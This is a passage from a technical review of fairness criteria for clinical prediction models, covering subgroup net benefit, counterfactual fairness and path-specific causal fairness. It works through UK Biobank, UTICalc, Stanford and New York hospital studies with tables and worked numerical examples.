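The value for a whole population is the average of the groups' values, weighted by group size, so choosing the best model and threshold for each group also maximises the population's value. As long as there is enough treatment for everyone, the health system does not have to choose between helping the worst-off group and helping the population as a whole.

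### Diabetes prevention in UK Biobank

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to UK Biobank, a large research database. Their first model predicted whether people aged 40 to 70 would develop type 2 diabetes within five years. The data covered 477,558 people, of whom 94.3% were white, 2.1% Asian and 1.6% Black. Doctors would refer anyone with a predicted risk of at least 15% to a programme of diet and exercise. The researchers assumed, based on an earlier trial, that the programme prevents 58% of cases.

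The table shows net benefit per 10,000 people in each subgroup for a model that includes ethnicity. A gain of 10 is worth as much as preventing diabetes in 10 people.

| Group | Five-year diabetes rate | Nobody referred | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.0% | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 3.2% | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 4.3% | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 6.2% | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

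Every group gained, and the Asian group gained most. The gap between the white and Asian groups narrowed by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66), from 421 to 373. Without ethnicity as a predictor, the model underestimated risk in the Asian, Black and other groups, and the Asian group gained 32 less (16 to 49). The researchers used more accurate risk predictions in the groups with more diabetes, rather than a fairness constraint, to reduce the gap.

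They also tested referring a random 5% of people. This narrowed the gap between the white and Asian groups by 25, but it produced so many false positives that both groups were worse off than if nobody had been referred. A hospital should therefore look at each group's value as well as the gap.

These results depend on the 58% figure holding for every group. If the programme were half as effective for Asian participants, their gain at the same threshold would fall from 55 to about 28. Undiagnosed diabetes would also distort the comparison, because a group whose cases went unrecorded would have a lower π and appear healthier than it was. Estimates for the smaller groups are also less precise, since only 320 Black participants developed diabetes.

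### Lung screening with and without enough scans

The second model predicted the risk of lung cancer within six years for 480,488 people, whom the researchers divided into fifths by how deprived their area was. Anyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would get a CT scan. The researchers assumed that screening prevents 20% of deaths from lung cancer.

Without screening, net benefit per 10,000 people was 9,975 in the least deprived fifth and 9,933 in the most deprived. Screening with a model that included deprivation raised net benefit by 5.0 (4.2 to 5.8) in the most deprived fifth and by 2.1 (1.6 to 2.6) in the next most deprived. The gap between the highest and lowest values fell from 42 to 38. Leaving deprivation out of the model made no meaningful difference, whereas leaving ethnicity out of the diabetes model did.

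These policies scanned just under 5% of people. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then considered a health system that could scan only 3% or 1%. It would have to raise the threshold above 1.5%, but could raise it less for the most deprived fifth. They looked for combinations of thresholds for which no alternative would improve both the population's total and the position of the most deprived fifth.

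With a limit of 3%, moving along these combinations changed the most deprived fifth's value by 4.2 per 10,000 and the population's by 0.8. With a limit of 1%, the figures were 2.8 and 0.7. Value moves between groups even though the total changes little. The total is a weighted average, so if the most deprived fifth gains 4.2 and the population loses 0.8, the other four-fifths lose about 2 per 10,000 on average.

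Whether that exchange is fair depends on values, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues leave the judgement to decision-makers. They also point out that a health system could buy more scans.

Matos and colleagues found 63 metrics, of which only subgroup net benefit measured clinical utility. They consider it particularly relevant but want it tested further. They also prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group to equality whatever the consequences.

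### When equal detection and equal utility disagree

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* argues that net benefit only adds up gains and losses and cannot represent risk aversion. The study instead traces each decision to its consequences, using UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections in young children with fever.

Doctors use UTICalc in two stages. If a child's predicted risk of urinary infection is at least 2%, they insert a catheter to collect urine, which is uncomfortable. If the risk is at least 5% after the urine test, they start antibiotics. The 2018 version used race as an input. The 2022 version replaced it with the duration of the fever and any history of urinary infection.

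The new version came much closer to equal opportunity. The difference in true positive rates between Black and other children fell from 44 to 14 percentage points (p < 0.0001). The two versions would recommend a catheter for similar shares of children (59% and 56%), but many individual recommendations changed.

| Change from the 2018 to the 2022 version | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
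| No catheter → catheter | 27 | 8 |
| Catheter → no catheter | 7 | 35 |
| Same recommendation | 78 | 137 |
| Total | 112 | 180 |

The recommendation changed for 30% of Black children and 24% of the others. Overall, 20 more Black children and 27 fewer other children would have a catheter.

The researchers then compared expected utility, the average value of the possible consequences weighted by their probability. It was 0.950 with both versions. The difference between the groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Black children were slightly better off with both versions. The researchers conclude that making a model's predictions fairer does not necessarily make its outcomes fairer.

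That conclusion is plausible in general, but this study is weak evidence that the children's outcomes stayed the same. After exclusions, the test set had only 292 children. If 7% had an infection, the usual rate among feverish children under two in emergency departments, the true positive rates would depend on about 20 children. A non-significant result in a sample this small does not rule out a real change, and the estimated gap in utility fell by more than half. The reported spread around that change, 0.0027, also looks too small for such a high p-value.

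The utilities raise further doubts. The researchers calculated them from what an insurer or patient might pay: $900 for a basic emergency visit, $1,300 for a visit with a catheter, about $24 for the procedure and $4 for antibiotics. They counted an untreated infection as the cost of another visit and more antibiotics, and gave no separate value to the child's discomfort or any lasting damage from an infection. They then transformed the costs so that high ones counted for more. Because they tuned this transformation to make the two options equally good at a risk of 2%, the utilities cannot independently support that threshold.

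With these utilities, giving antibiotics without a test always had the highest expected utility, so the researchers removed that option. This suggests that the utilities put too little weight on the harms of unnecessary antibiotics. The researchers also calculated expected utility from the models' predicted probabilities, not from what happened to the children. Because the 2022 version added two inputs as well as removing race, the study cannot show how much of any change came from removing race.

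### Matching the criterion to the decision

The table lists common situations, a criterion for each, and a finding that should make a hospital reconsider that criterion. If a decision fits several rows, the hospital should first check whether it can trust the recorded outcome, because most of the criteria depend on it.

| Clinical situation | Criterion | What would overturn the match |
|---|---|---|
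| Missed cases and false alarms both do serious harm, as in rapid infection screening | Equalised odds, with each rate reported separately | Doctors miss or mislabel the outcome more often in one group, or real differences in risk explain the gap and treatment is not scarce |
| A missed case is far worse than a false alarm, as with circulatory failure | Equal true positive rates at a fixed alarm rate | Staff start to ignore alerts for the group with more false alarms |
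| Everyone wants a scarce place and would gain equally from it | Demographic parity | Some patients gain more than others, and the hospital can measure who they are |
| The recorded outcome reflects unequal access to care, and no better one is available | Demographic parity, perhaps among patients with similar illnesses | Testing a random sample shows that the groups' true rates differ |
| Staff may dismiss alerts that are often wrong | Equal positive predictive values | Equalising them leaves many more missed cases in one group |
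| Staff can see only a few patients and want to find the most cases | Calibration in every group, with patients ranked by risk | The patients at highest risk are not those whom staff can help most |
| A patient and doctor weigh a treatment that is not scarce, such as a statin | Calibration in every group, with one threshold | The treatment's benefit or harm differs between groups, so the threshold should too |
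| A health system wants to know whether a model narrows a health gap | Subgroup net benefit, reported for each group | The assumed treatment effect does not hold in one group, or plausible thresholds give different answers |

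## Counterfactual fairness and an early test on hospital records

Counterfactual fairness compares a patient with a hypothetical version of the same patient in another group, whereas equal error rates, equal calibration and subgroup net benefit compare different patients. Nobody can observe the hypothetical version, so a developer has to calculate it from assumptions about how group membership affects the rest of the patient's record.

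### Structural causal models

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable to a causal graph, so that a developer can calculate the size of each influence. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, list four parts:

- background variables, U, whose causes lie outside the model
- observed variables, V, which the model explains
- structural equations, F, which calculate each observed variable from its direct causes and the background variables
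- a probability distribution for the background variables

Suppose the severity of a disease affects whether doctors give a treatment, and severity and treatment both affect survival. To predict survival if everyone had the treatment, an analyst replaces the equation for treatment with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. This is called an intervention. The predicted survival rate can differ from the rate among patients who actually had the treatment. If doctors mostly treat the sickest patients, those patients may die more often than others even though the treatment helps them.

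A counterfactual concerns a particular patient, so the calculation also has to use what the record reveals about that patient.

### Calculating a counterfactual

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use three steps:

1. Infer the patient's background variables from their record.
2. Change the sensitive attribute in the equations.
3. Recalculate the variables it affects, and then the prediction, keeping the background variables as they were.

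Let S be the prediction, X the rest of the record and a the patient's actual group. S(A←b) is the prediction after changing the group to b. A model is counterfactually fair if:

P(S(A←a) = s | X = x, A = a) = P(S(A←b) = s | X = x, A = a), for every s and b

Both sides describe the same patient, who has record x and belongs to group a. The definition uses probabilities because a record may not determine the background variables exactly.

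Suppose the number of diagnoses recorded for a patient, X, depends on the patient's illness burden, U, and group membership, A, so that X = U − 2A, where A is 1 for an underserved group and 0 for everyone else. A model ignores group membership and adds 4 percentage points of risk for each recorded diagnosis, so it predicts a 12% risk for a member of the underserved group with 3 recorded diagnoses.

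1. The patient's illness burden is 3 + 2, or 5.
2. In the other group, A would be 0.
3. The patient would have 5 recorded diagnoses, and the model would predict 20%.

The model is therefore not counterfactually fair. The developer could correct it by adding 2 to the number of recorded diagnoses for everyone in the underserved group. The model would then predict 20% for this patient in either group.

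### When the correction helps

Whether 20% is the right answer depends on why the group has two fewer diagnoses.

| For this patient | Doctors missed two diagnoses | The group really has less disease |
|---|---|---|
| Actual conditions | 5 | 3 |
| Actual risk | 20% | 12% |
| Original prediction, 12% | Too low | Correct |
| Corrected prediction, 20% | Correct | Too high |

The equation X = U − 2A is the same in both cases, so counterfactual fairness requires a correction in both. If the group really has less disease, the burden of 5 is what the patient would have had in the other group, not their actual burden.

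A hospital that records later outcomes reliably can find out which explanation is right by comparing patients in the two groups who have 3 recorded diagnoses. If doctors missed diagnoses in the underserved group, 20% of these patients in that group will have the outcome, compared with 12% in the other group. If the difference in disease is real, the figure will be 12% in both.

If the outcomes are reliable, though, the hospital may not need a counterfactual method. An ordinary model that uses both the number of diagnoses and group membership would learn the correct risk in either case. Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple model of car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. A linear model that predicts accidents from car colour alone is unfair to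 them, and adding race as an input makes it counterfactually fair.

Counterfactual fairness conflicts with accuracy when the sensitive attribute affects the real risk. Suppose the underserved group really has less disease and makes up 20% of patients. At an illness burden of 5, the risk is 12% in that group and 20% in everyone else. A model fitted to predict the outcome from illness burden alone would give all these patients a risk of 18.4%, the average weighted by group size. This is 6.4 points too high for the underserved group and 1.6 points too low for everyone else. Neither group benefits from the error when the model is used to decide about statins.

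The case for the correction is stronger when people compete for a place. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) considers applicants for loans and university places whose real chance of success is lower because of prejudice or hardship. Silva, who helped to develop counterfactual fairness, argues that institutions should not accept this disadvantage as inevitable and should share the burden if an applicant fails. They could use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by a counterfactually fair score. A care management programme might do the same, although giving a place to someone with less need would deny it to someone sicker.

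If doctors also miss outcomes in the underserved group, comparing recorded outcomes will not show which explanation is right. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) proposes predicting whether doctors would diagnose a patient if they tested everyone as they test the better-served group. This would correct for unequal testing but keep real differences in risk, so the sensitive attribute could affect predictions only along some causal paths.

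### Why few clinical variables qualify

Kusner and colleagues show that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the sensitive attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. The developer then needs only a list of the variables that the attribute affects, not equations. In the first section's causal graph, childhood diabetes is safe to use because it comes before deprivation. If using a cause of the sensitive attribute seems unfair, they suggest treating that cause as sensitive too.

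They warn that many problems have "few, if any" suitable variables, and this is especially true in medicine. Deprivation can affect every input to the PREVENT equations except age and sex. Hospital records add few suitable variables, because they include a diagnosis, prescription or test result only if the patient saw a doctor.

A developer who wants to use the affected variables must separate out the part that the attribute did not cause. Kusner and colleagues showed two ways to do this with data on 21,790 US law students. They wanted to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam, but believed that race and sex affected both inputs. One model inferred a hidden variable for each student's knowledge. The other subtracted from each input the score expected for the student's race and sex, and used the remainder.

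| Model | Typical error in predicted grade |
|---|---|
| All variables, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Without race and sex | 0.894 |
| Remainder after subtracting the expected scores | 0.918 |
| Hidden knowledge variable | 0.929 |

The counterfactually fair models had slightly larger errors. Kusner and colleagues measured those errors against recorded grades, which they also considered biased, so some of the increase may come from removing bias.

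A hospital could use the subtraction method by comparing each patient's number of diagnoses with their group's average. This would attribute the whole average difference between groups to the sensitive attribute, including any part due to which patients entered the data.

### Individual equalised counterfactual odds

Counterfactual fairness does not account for whether the patient's outcome would also have been different. Pfohl and colleagues addressed this in their 2019 study, which assigns the patient a value of 1 for a correct prediction and subtracts α₀ for a false positive or α₁ for a false negative.

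Suppose a patient would develop sepsis as a member of group a but not as a member of group b. Counterfactual fairness requires the same prediction in both cases. If the model flags the patient, the benefit is 1 in group a and 1 − α₀ in group b. If it does not, the benefit is 1 − α₁ in group a and 1 in group b. Either way, the patient is better off in one group than in the other. The same prediction gives the same benefit if the patient's outcome would be the same in both groups.

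Pfohl and colleagues therefore require equal predictions only when the outcomes match. They call this individual equalised counterfactual odds:

P(S(A←a) = s | X = x, Y(A←a) = y, A = a) = P(S(A←b) = s | X = x, Y(A←b) = y, A = a)

Here Y(A←b) is the outcome the patient would have had in group b. A perfect model meets this criterion, as it meets equalised odds, but it is not counterfactually fair if the sensitive attribute affects the outcome.

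For an imperfect model, the two criteria can be almost the same. In the worked example, suppose the underserved group really has less disease, so an accurate model would give the patient a risk of 12% in their own group and 20% in the other. Many such patients would stay well in either group, but their predictions would still differ, so the model fails both criteria. The new criterion can give a different result when the outcome provides information about the patient's background variables that the record does not.

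### Training with counterfactual patients

To build a model that comes close to meeting the criterion, Pfohl and colleagues minimise a loss with three parts:

Loss = error for the real patient + λ₁ × error for the counterfactual patients + λ₂ × squared difference in log-odds

The counterfactual patients are versions of the real patient in each of the other groups. The last part of the loss compares the real patient's prediction with each of theirs, but only when the outcomes match. The log-odds of a risk p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so risks of 12% and 20% have log-odds of about −1.99 and −1.39, and the squared difference is 0.37. If λ₂ is 10, this adds 3.7 to the loss. Predicting a 20% risk for a patient who does not have the outcome adds only 0.22 to the ordinary error, so a large λ₂ pushes the model strongly towards equal predictions.

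The method needs a structural causal model to generate the counterfactual patients, and nobody has one for a full hospital record. Pfohl and colleagues assumed a simple causal graph and trained neural networks to learn the rest:

```
background variables → record
background variables → outcome
sensitive attribute → record
sensitive attribute → outcome
```

The researchers used a variational autoencoder. Its encoder converts a patient's record and group into a probability distribution over 128 numbers, which stand for the background variables. Its decoder uses the patient's group and a random draw from this distribution to reconstruct the record and the outcome. To generate a counterfactual patient, the researchers kept the 128 numbers, changed the group and ran the decoder again.

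The graph has no arrow from the record to the outcome, although the record includes drugs and procedures that could affect how long a patient stays. Training also pushed the 128 numbers towards the same distribution in every group. The autoencoder therefore treats average differences between groups as effects of the sensitive attribute, as the subtraction method does. If a hospital's Black patients were sicker on average because of how other clinics referred them, the autoencoder would tend to treat the extra illness as an effect of being Black.

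### The Stanford experiment

Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on 129,633 adults who had spent more than 24 hours in hospital at Stanford since 2010. Each model made its prediction just before midnight on the day of admission. The outcomes were a stay of at least seven days (20.1% of patients) and death in hospital (2.3%). The records contained 368,117 variables, most of which showed whether a given diagnosis, prescription, procedure or test had ever appeared in the patient's history.

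The researchers trained separate models for race and ethnicity, sex and age. The table gives the AUCs for race and ethnicity.

| Model | AUC, long stay | AUC, death |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| Fairness method, λ₂ = 0 | 0.843 | 0.859 |
| λ₂ = 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.856 |
| λ₂ = 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.820 |
| λ₂ = 1 | 0.845 | 0.800 |
| λ₂ = 10 | 0.843 | 0.800 |

The loss of accuracy was small for long stays but large for deaths.

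The penalty for unequal predictions caused only part of this loss. The AUC for long stays had already fallen to 0.843 when λ₂ was 0, and raising λ₂ made no further difference. This is probably partly because the fair models used the 128 numbers and the patient's group instead of the full record. The λ₂ = 0 models also weighted errors for counterfactual patients ten times as heavily as errors for real ones. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

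For sex, the AUC for death was 0.879 with no penalty and 0.872 at λ₂ = 1, but dropped to 0.760 at λ₂ = 10. For age it fell more steadily, from 0.869 to 0.810.

The method made predictions more equal by its own measure. When λ₂ was 0, changing a Black patient's race lowered the predicted risk of a long stay on average, even when the outcome stayed the same, and changing other patients' race to Black raised it. Modest penalties greatly reduced these differences. Raising λ₂ from 0 to 10 cut the average squared difference in log-odds for long stays by a factor of almost 1,000.

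However, the same autoencoder generated the counterfactual patients for both training and testing. The predictions became more equal within that learned model, but this does not establish that Black patients at Stanford would have received fairer predictions. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model can match all the observed data and still be wrong about the counterfactuals, so a predictor that passes their test may be unfair in reality. They proposed simulations and sensitivity analyses next.

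### Simpler tests and newer generators

A simpler test is to change only the group in the patient's record. *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, a study of emergency departments, cites Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness and describes it as requiring the same prediction however a patient is classified by sex, race or ethnicity.

Testing a model by changing only the patient's group can give the wrong answer. In the worked example, the original model ignores group membership, so it predicts 12% before and after the change and passes. The corrected model adds the two missing diagnoses to the patient's 3 recorded ones and predicts 20%. If only the group changes, it no longer adds them and predicts 12%, so it fails even though it is the counterfactually fair model.

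Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, compared this shortcut with a language model that rewrote records. They used data from UTICalc, the urinary infection calculator. The language model received a child's record and changed race, along with anything that race might plausibly have affected. The researchers checked the rewritten records against a causal graph they had estimated from the data. They discarded 127 of the 398 records and kept 271.

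They then trained a neural network to predict infection, with race as an input, and used the pairs of records to adjust its internal calculations so that race had less influence. With pairs that differed only in race, the average effect of race on the predicted probability fell by 15.4 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 5.5 points. With the language model's pairs, the effect fell by 2.1 points and accuracy did not change. Anderson and colleagues suspect that changing race alone creates unrealistic records, but the two sets of pairs also differed in size and in how they were filtered.

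Most of the improvement came from reducing the direct effect of race. A developer could remove that effect entirely by leaving race out, as the 2022 version of UTICalc does. The method did little to reduce the effect of race through other variables, which is the harder problem. The researchers' check on the rewritten records was also weak, because they estimated the graph by assuming linear relationships and no hidden common causes.

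*KAISEN* avoids the problem by using simulated patients whose proxies for group membership are known. It shifts these proxies towards another group's average and warns that this is not a causal intervention on real patients.

### Does it reduce to demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is nearly equivalent to requiring a model to flag equal shares of each group. If counterfactual fairness required only that, a hospital would not need the causal model.

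They first show that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the background variables have the same distribution in every group. In the worked example, if illness burden has the same distribution in both groups, a model that flags everyone with a burden of at least 5 will flag the same share of each group.

This argument fails when something else causes both the sensitive attribute and the inputs. For example, the earlier model that used only childhood diabetes is counterfactually fair but can flag more deprived patients. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the implication only for models without such confounding.

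Rosenblatt and Witter make the more controversial converse claim that any model satisfying demographic parity needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair. They treat the model's own prediction as the background variable, which by definition stays the same when the attribute changes.

Silva objects that calling a number a background variable does not make it a cause of anything in the person's life. In Silva's counterexample, a model scores people by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. If the scores have the same bell-shaped distribution in each group, the model satisfies demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between the scores the same person would have in each group. Nobody can measure this correlation, because each person is observed in only one group.

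Suppose a hospital flags the top 10% of each group, those scoring above 1.28, and a patient has a score of 1.5. If the correlation between a patient's actual score and their score in the other group is 1, this patient would score the same in the other group and the hospital would still flag them. If the correlation is 0.5, their expected score in the other group is 0.75, and the chance of a flag is only about 27%. The hospital's data would look the same in both cases.

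Rosenblatt and Witter accept that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness for a causal model that is already specified, but their theorem lets the analyst choose the causal model afterwards. A hospital cannot do this because its causal model has to describe its patients, which makes Silva's objection decisive for clinical use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still treats the equivalence as established.

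Demographic parity can also hide unfair treatment of individuals. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that admits equal shares of men and women but chooses only women who faced few barriers.

Rosenblatt and Witter show experimentally that a simple method can perform about as well as a causal one. They gave each law student the same rank in the whole population as the student had within their own group. This kept the order of students within each group and gave a typical error of 0.921, compared with 0.936 for their version of the hidden-knowledge model. The subtraction method had a lower error, 0.908, but did not satisfy demographic parity.

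### Which group criterion matches

Other group criteria can match counterfactual fairness, depending on how the data became biased. Anthis and Veitch (2023) work out three cases in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*.

| Source of bias | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The sensitive attribute affects how the outcome is recorded | Doctors miss more cases in one group | Demographic parity |
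| The outcome and the attribute affect who enters the data | Sick people and better-off people are more likely to have laboratory tests | Equalised odds |
| The inputs and the attribute affect who enters the data | A bank's customers choose it partly because of their finances | Calibration |

These matches hold only if the attribute has no effect on the real outcome and nothing else causes both the attribute and the other variables. Anthis and Veitch also assume that no causal effects exactly cancel out. Silva's model uses group membership to cancel the group's effect, so passing the matching test would not prove it was counterfactually fair. A hospital therefore needs to know how its data became biased before it can choose one of these tests.

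Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, prove a closer connection with demographic parity. In their setting, a model is counterfactually fair exactly when its predictions have the same distribution in every group among people with the same value of the background variable. In the worked example, the model would have to treat the two groups alike on average at every level of burden, such as among patients with a burden of 5, and not just flag equal shares of the two groups overall.

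The proof assumes that the background variable is independent of the sensitive attribute and that the developer can recover it exactly from the record. It also changes what a counterfactual means. Suppose a patient has an extra diagnosis because a doctor happened to order a blood test. Generali Lince and colleagues redraw such chance events at random instead of carrying them over to the other group, so the patient's counterfactual predictions are those of people in that group with the same burden. This avoids Silva's unknown correlation by assuming that only the burden links a patient's records in the two groups.

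Under these assumptions, a developer can correct an existing model without retraining it. The method finds a patient's rank among members of their own group with the same burden, then averages the predictions at that rank across all groups, weighted by group size. For example, the middle-ranked patients with a burden of 5 might have predicted risks of 12% in the underserved group and 20% in the other. If the underserved group makes up 20% of patients, both predictions become 18.4%. This is the same compromise as before, and it produces the same errors if the difference in risk is real.

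The guaranteed limit on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of patients used for the correction, so halving it takes about eight times as many patients. More patients will not help if the estimated burden is wrong. To check that estimate, a hospital needs a measure of illness that does not depend on how often people see a doctor.

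## Choosing which causal paths may influence a prediction

Counterfactual fairness blocks every effect of the sensitive attribute on a prediction, including effects that act through the patient's real risk. A developer may have reason to block only some of them. For example, sex can affect a person's risk of a heart attack through hormones, smoking or working conditions. It can also affect whether a heart attack is recorded, through how often the person sees a doctor and whether the doctor recognises the symptoms. Blocking the effects through hormones and smoking would make the model misjudge risk, but keeping the effects of missed visits and missed diagnoses could make it repeat gaps in care.

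Path-specific fairness lets the attribute influence predictions along permitted causal paths but not along others. Pfohl and colleagues describe it as a relaxation of counterfactual fairness. A path can run through a measuring device. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen with a light sensor on the finger, tend to read too high in patients with darker skin, which may wrongly reassure a doctor. A hospital might want to block this path but keep one that runs through lung disease. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) applies the approach to decisions based on these readings.

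### The standard fairness model

Nobody can draw every arrow between the hundreds of variables in a hospital record. The standard fairness model, from *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), avoids this by sorting them into four groups:

- the sensitive attribute, A
- confounders, Z, which are associated with the attribute but not caused by it, such as age
- mediators, W, which the attribute may affect, such as chronic illness
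- the outcome, Y

```
A → Y
A → W → Y
Z → W
Z → Y
A ↔ Z
```

The double-headed arrow stands for an association that arises outside the graph. The developer has to put each variable in the right group and assume that no unrecorded variable confounds the effects, but doesn't need to know how the mediators affect one another.

The model splits the gap between groups a and b into three effects. Let Y(b) be a patient's outcome if they were in group b, and let Y(b, W(a)) be their outcome if they were in group b but had the mediators they would have had in group a.

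Direct effect = P(Y(b, W(a)) = 1) − P(Y(a) = 1)

Indirect effect = P(Y(b) = 1) − P(Y(b, W(a)) = 1)

Spurious effect = [P(Y = 1 | A = b) − P(Y(b) = 1)] − [P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y(a) = 1)]

The direct effect measures what happens when the group changes and the mediators stay fixed, while the indirect effect measures what happens when the mediators change and the group stays fixed. The spurious effect is the part of the gap that arises because the groups differ in confounders such as age. *Fair Enough?* (2023) describes spurious effects as lying causally before the attribute, so changing a patient's group would not change them. The three lines add up to P(Y = 1 | A = b) − P(Y = 1 | A = a), the observed gap, because all the other terms cancel.

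"Direct" only means that the effect does not pass through any variable in W. If the record omits diet, an effect of race through diet will appear as a direct effect of race.

### A linear example

Suppose a patient's risk of an outcome, in percentage points, is:

Risk = 4 + 1 × A + 3 × W + 2 × Z

A is 1 for an underserved group and 0 for everyone else, W is the number of chronic conditions, and Z is the patient's age above 40, in decades. Being in the underserved group adds two chronic conditions, so its members average three and other patients average one. The underserved group is also younger, with an average age of 60 instead of 70. Its average risk is 4 + 1 + 9 + 4 = 18%, and everyone else's is 4 + 0 + 3 + 6 = 13%.

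| Effect | Difference between the groups | Risk per unit | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Group membership | 1 point | +1 |
| Indirect | 2 more chronic conditions | 3 points | +6 |
| Spurious | 1 decade younger | 2 points | −2 |
| Total | | | +5 |

If the hospital forbids only the direct effect, the predicted gap should be 4 points. If the developer tried to achieve this by dropping A and refitting the model, the weight on chronic conditions would rise above 3, because these conditions are more common in the underserved group and would partly stand in for group membership. The definition in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) rules this out because it requires a forbidden path to have no effect on the prediction and a permitted path to keep the effect it has in the data.

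If the hospital also forbids the indirect effect, only the spurious effect remains. The model will then predict a risk 2 points lower for the underserved group, although that group's real risk is 5 points higher.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) adds an option between forbidding a causal path and permitting it without limit. Predictions may reflect the difference between groups that the path already causes in the outcome, but converting a predicted risk into a yes-or-no decision must not increase that difference.

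### A pipeline for hospital records

Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, turn the standard fairness model into a procedure:

1. Define the variables. The developer picks an outcome and a sensitive attribute for which researchers have already documented a disparity. The mediators are the clinical record: diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests. The confounders are other demographic details, any illnesses known at the start, and the number of visits per year.
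2. Estimate the direct, indirect and spurious effects in the data.
3. Train an ordinary model and estimate the same effects on its flags.
4. Choose which effects to reduce, by comparing the data with the model and with what researchers know about the disparity.
5. Retrain the model in several ways, then compare accuracy and the chosen effects.

Visit frequency is a rough proxy for access to health care and trust in it, which records do not contain. Sick people also see doctors more often, whatever their access or trust. Treating visit frequency as a confounder assumes that race and sex do not affect how often people see a doctor. If discrimination keeps some Black patients away from clinics, visit frequency is a mediator, and part of the effect that the pipeline classifies as spurious is an effect of race.

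The effects are also hard to estimate from records with many features. In simulations with 750 clinical features and 50,000 patients, estimates of the direct effect were wrong by 39% on average. Keeping only the 20% of features that best predicted the outcome cut the error to 11%. But with 1,250 features and the same number of patients, this selection raised the error from 22% to 44%.

### Four diseases

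Kashyap's team tested the pipeline on four diseases, in patients already at risk of each. For heart attack, lupus and type 2 diabetes, they used the records of about 5.3 million patients at a New York medical centre. For schizophrenia, they used insurance claims from 25 million people on Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, and made predictions a year after a first diagnosis of psychosis.

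The table gives the effects in percentage points, first on recorded diagnoses and then on the ordinary model's flags. It compares men with women for heart attack and lupus, and Black with White patients for diabetes and schizophrenia.

| Disease | Direct, data → model | Indirect, data → model | Spurious, data → model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.3 → 7.3 | 0.8 → 15.3 | −0.1 → −0.5 |
| Lupus | −0.2 → −3.8 | 0.0 → −1.2 | 0.0 → −0.2 |
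| Type 2 diabetes | 1.4 → 3.3 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| Schizophrenia | 1.8 → 12.0 | 1.7 → 1.5 | −1.6 → −6.9 |

Kashyap and colleagues conclude that models trained without regard to fairness increase unfair effects by unpredictable amounts. However, the increases are partly due to how many people the models flag. The study's thresholds balance sensitivity and specificity, which for a rare disease usually means flagging far more people than develop it. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack and the model flags 30%. If both rates are a tenth higher in men than in women, the difference is about 0.1 percentage points in diagnoses and 3 in flags, even though the relative difference is the same.

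The direction of the indirect effects is also uncertain. The study's formula gives them the opposite sign to the one its totals imply, and its interpretations use the formula's sign for three diseases but the totals' sign for heart attack. This inconsistency doesn't affect the sizes of the effects.

The researchers used outside evidence to choose which effects to reduce. For heart attack, they chose the direct and indirect effects, because doctors underdiagnose women whose symptoms differ from the typical male pattern. For schizophrenia, they made the direct effect the main target, because doctors overdiagnose the disease in Black patients. The spurious effect was a secondary target.

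Lupus is harder to judge. In one experiment the study cites, clinicians were less likely to diagnose lupus in men than in women with identical symptoms. But men make up only 4% to 22% of diagnosed patients, and much of the difference between the sexes may be real. The direct effect combines the real difference with clinicians' bias, so blocking it removes both. Diabetes raises the same problem. The study interprets the direct effect as overdiagnosis in Black patients, but it also cites evidence that diabetes is more common among them and that existing calculators underestimate their risk.

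### No single best correction

The researchers then compared several corrections. Resampling averages predictions over an adjusted population in which the targeted effects are absent. Another method adds a penalty during training to reduce chosen effects in the model's predictions. Two simpler methods select features. One drops the features that differ most between the groups, and the other weighs that difference against how well each feature predicts the outcome.

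| Disease | Model | AUC | Direct effect | Other targeted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Ordinary | 0.812 | 7.3 | 15.3 (indirect) |
| | Resampling | 0.808 | 0.7* | 10.7 |
| | Most different features dropped | 0.695 | −0.6* | 2.7 |
| Lupus | Ordinary | 0.625 | −3.8 | none |
| | Race and sex omitted | 0.726 | −8.9 | none |
| | Most different features dropped | 0.680 | −0.9* | none |
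| Type 2 diabetes | Ordinary | 0.723 | 3.3 | 5.9 (indirect) |
| | Resampling | 0.743 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| | Penalty on all three effects | 0.689 | −1.1* | 0.9* |
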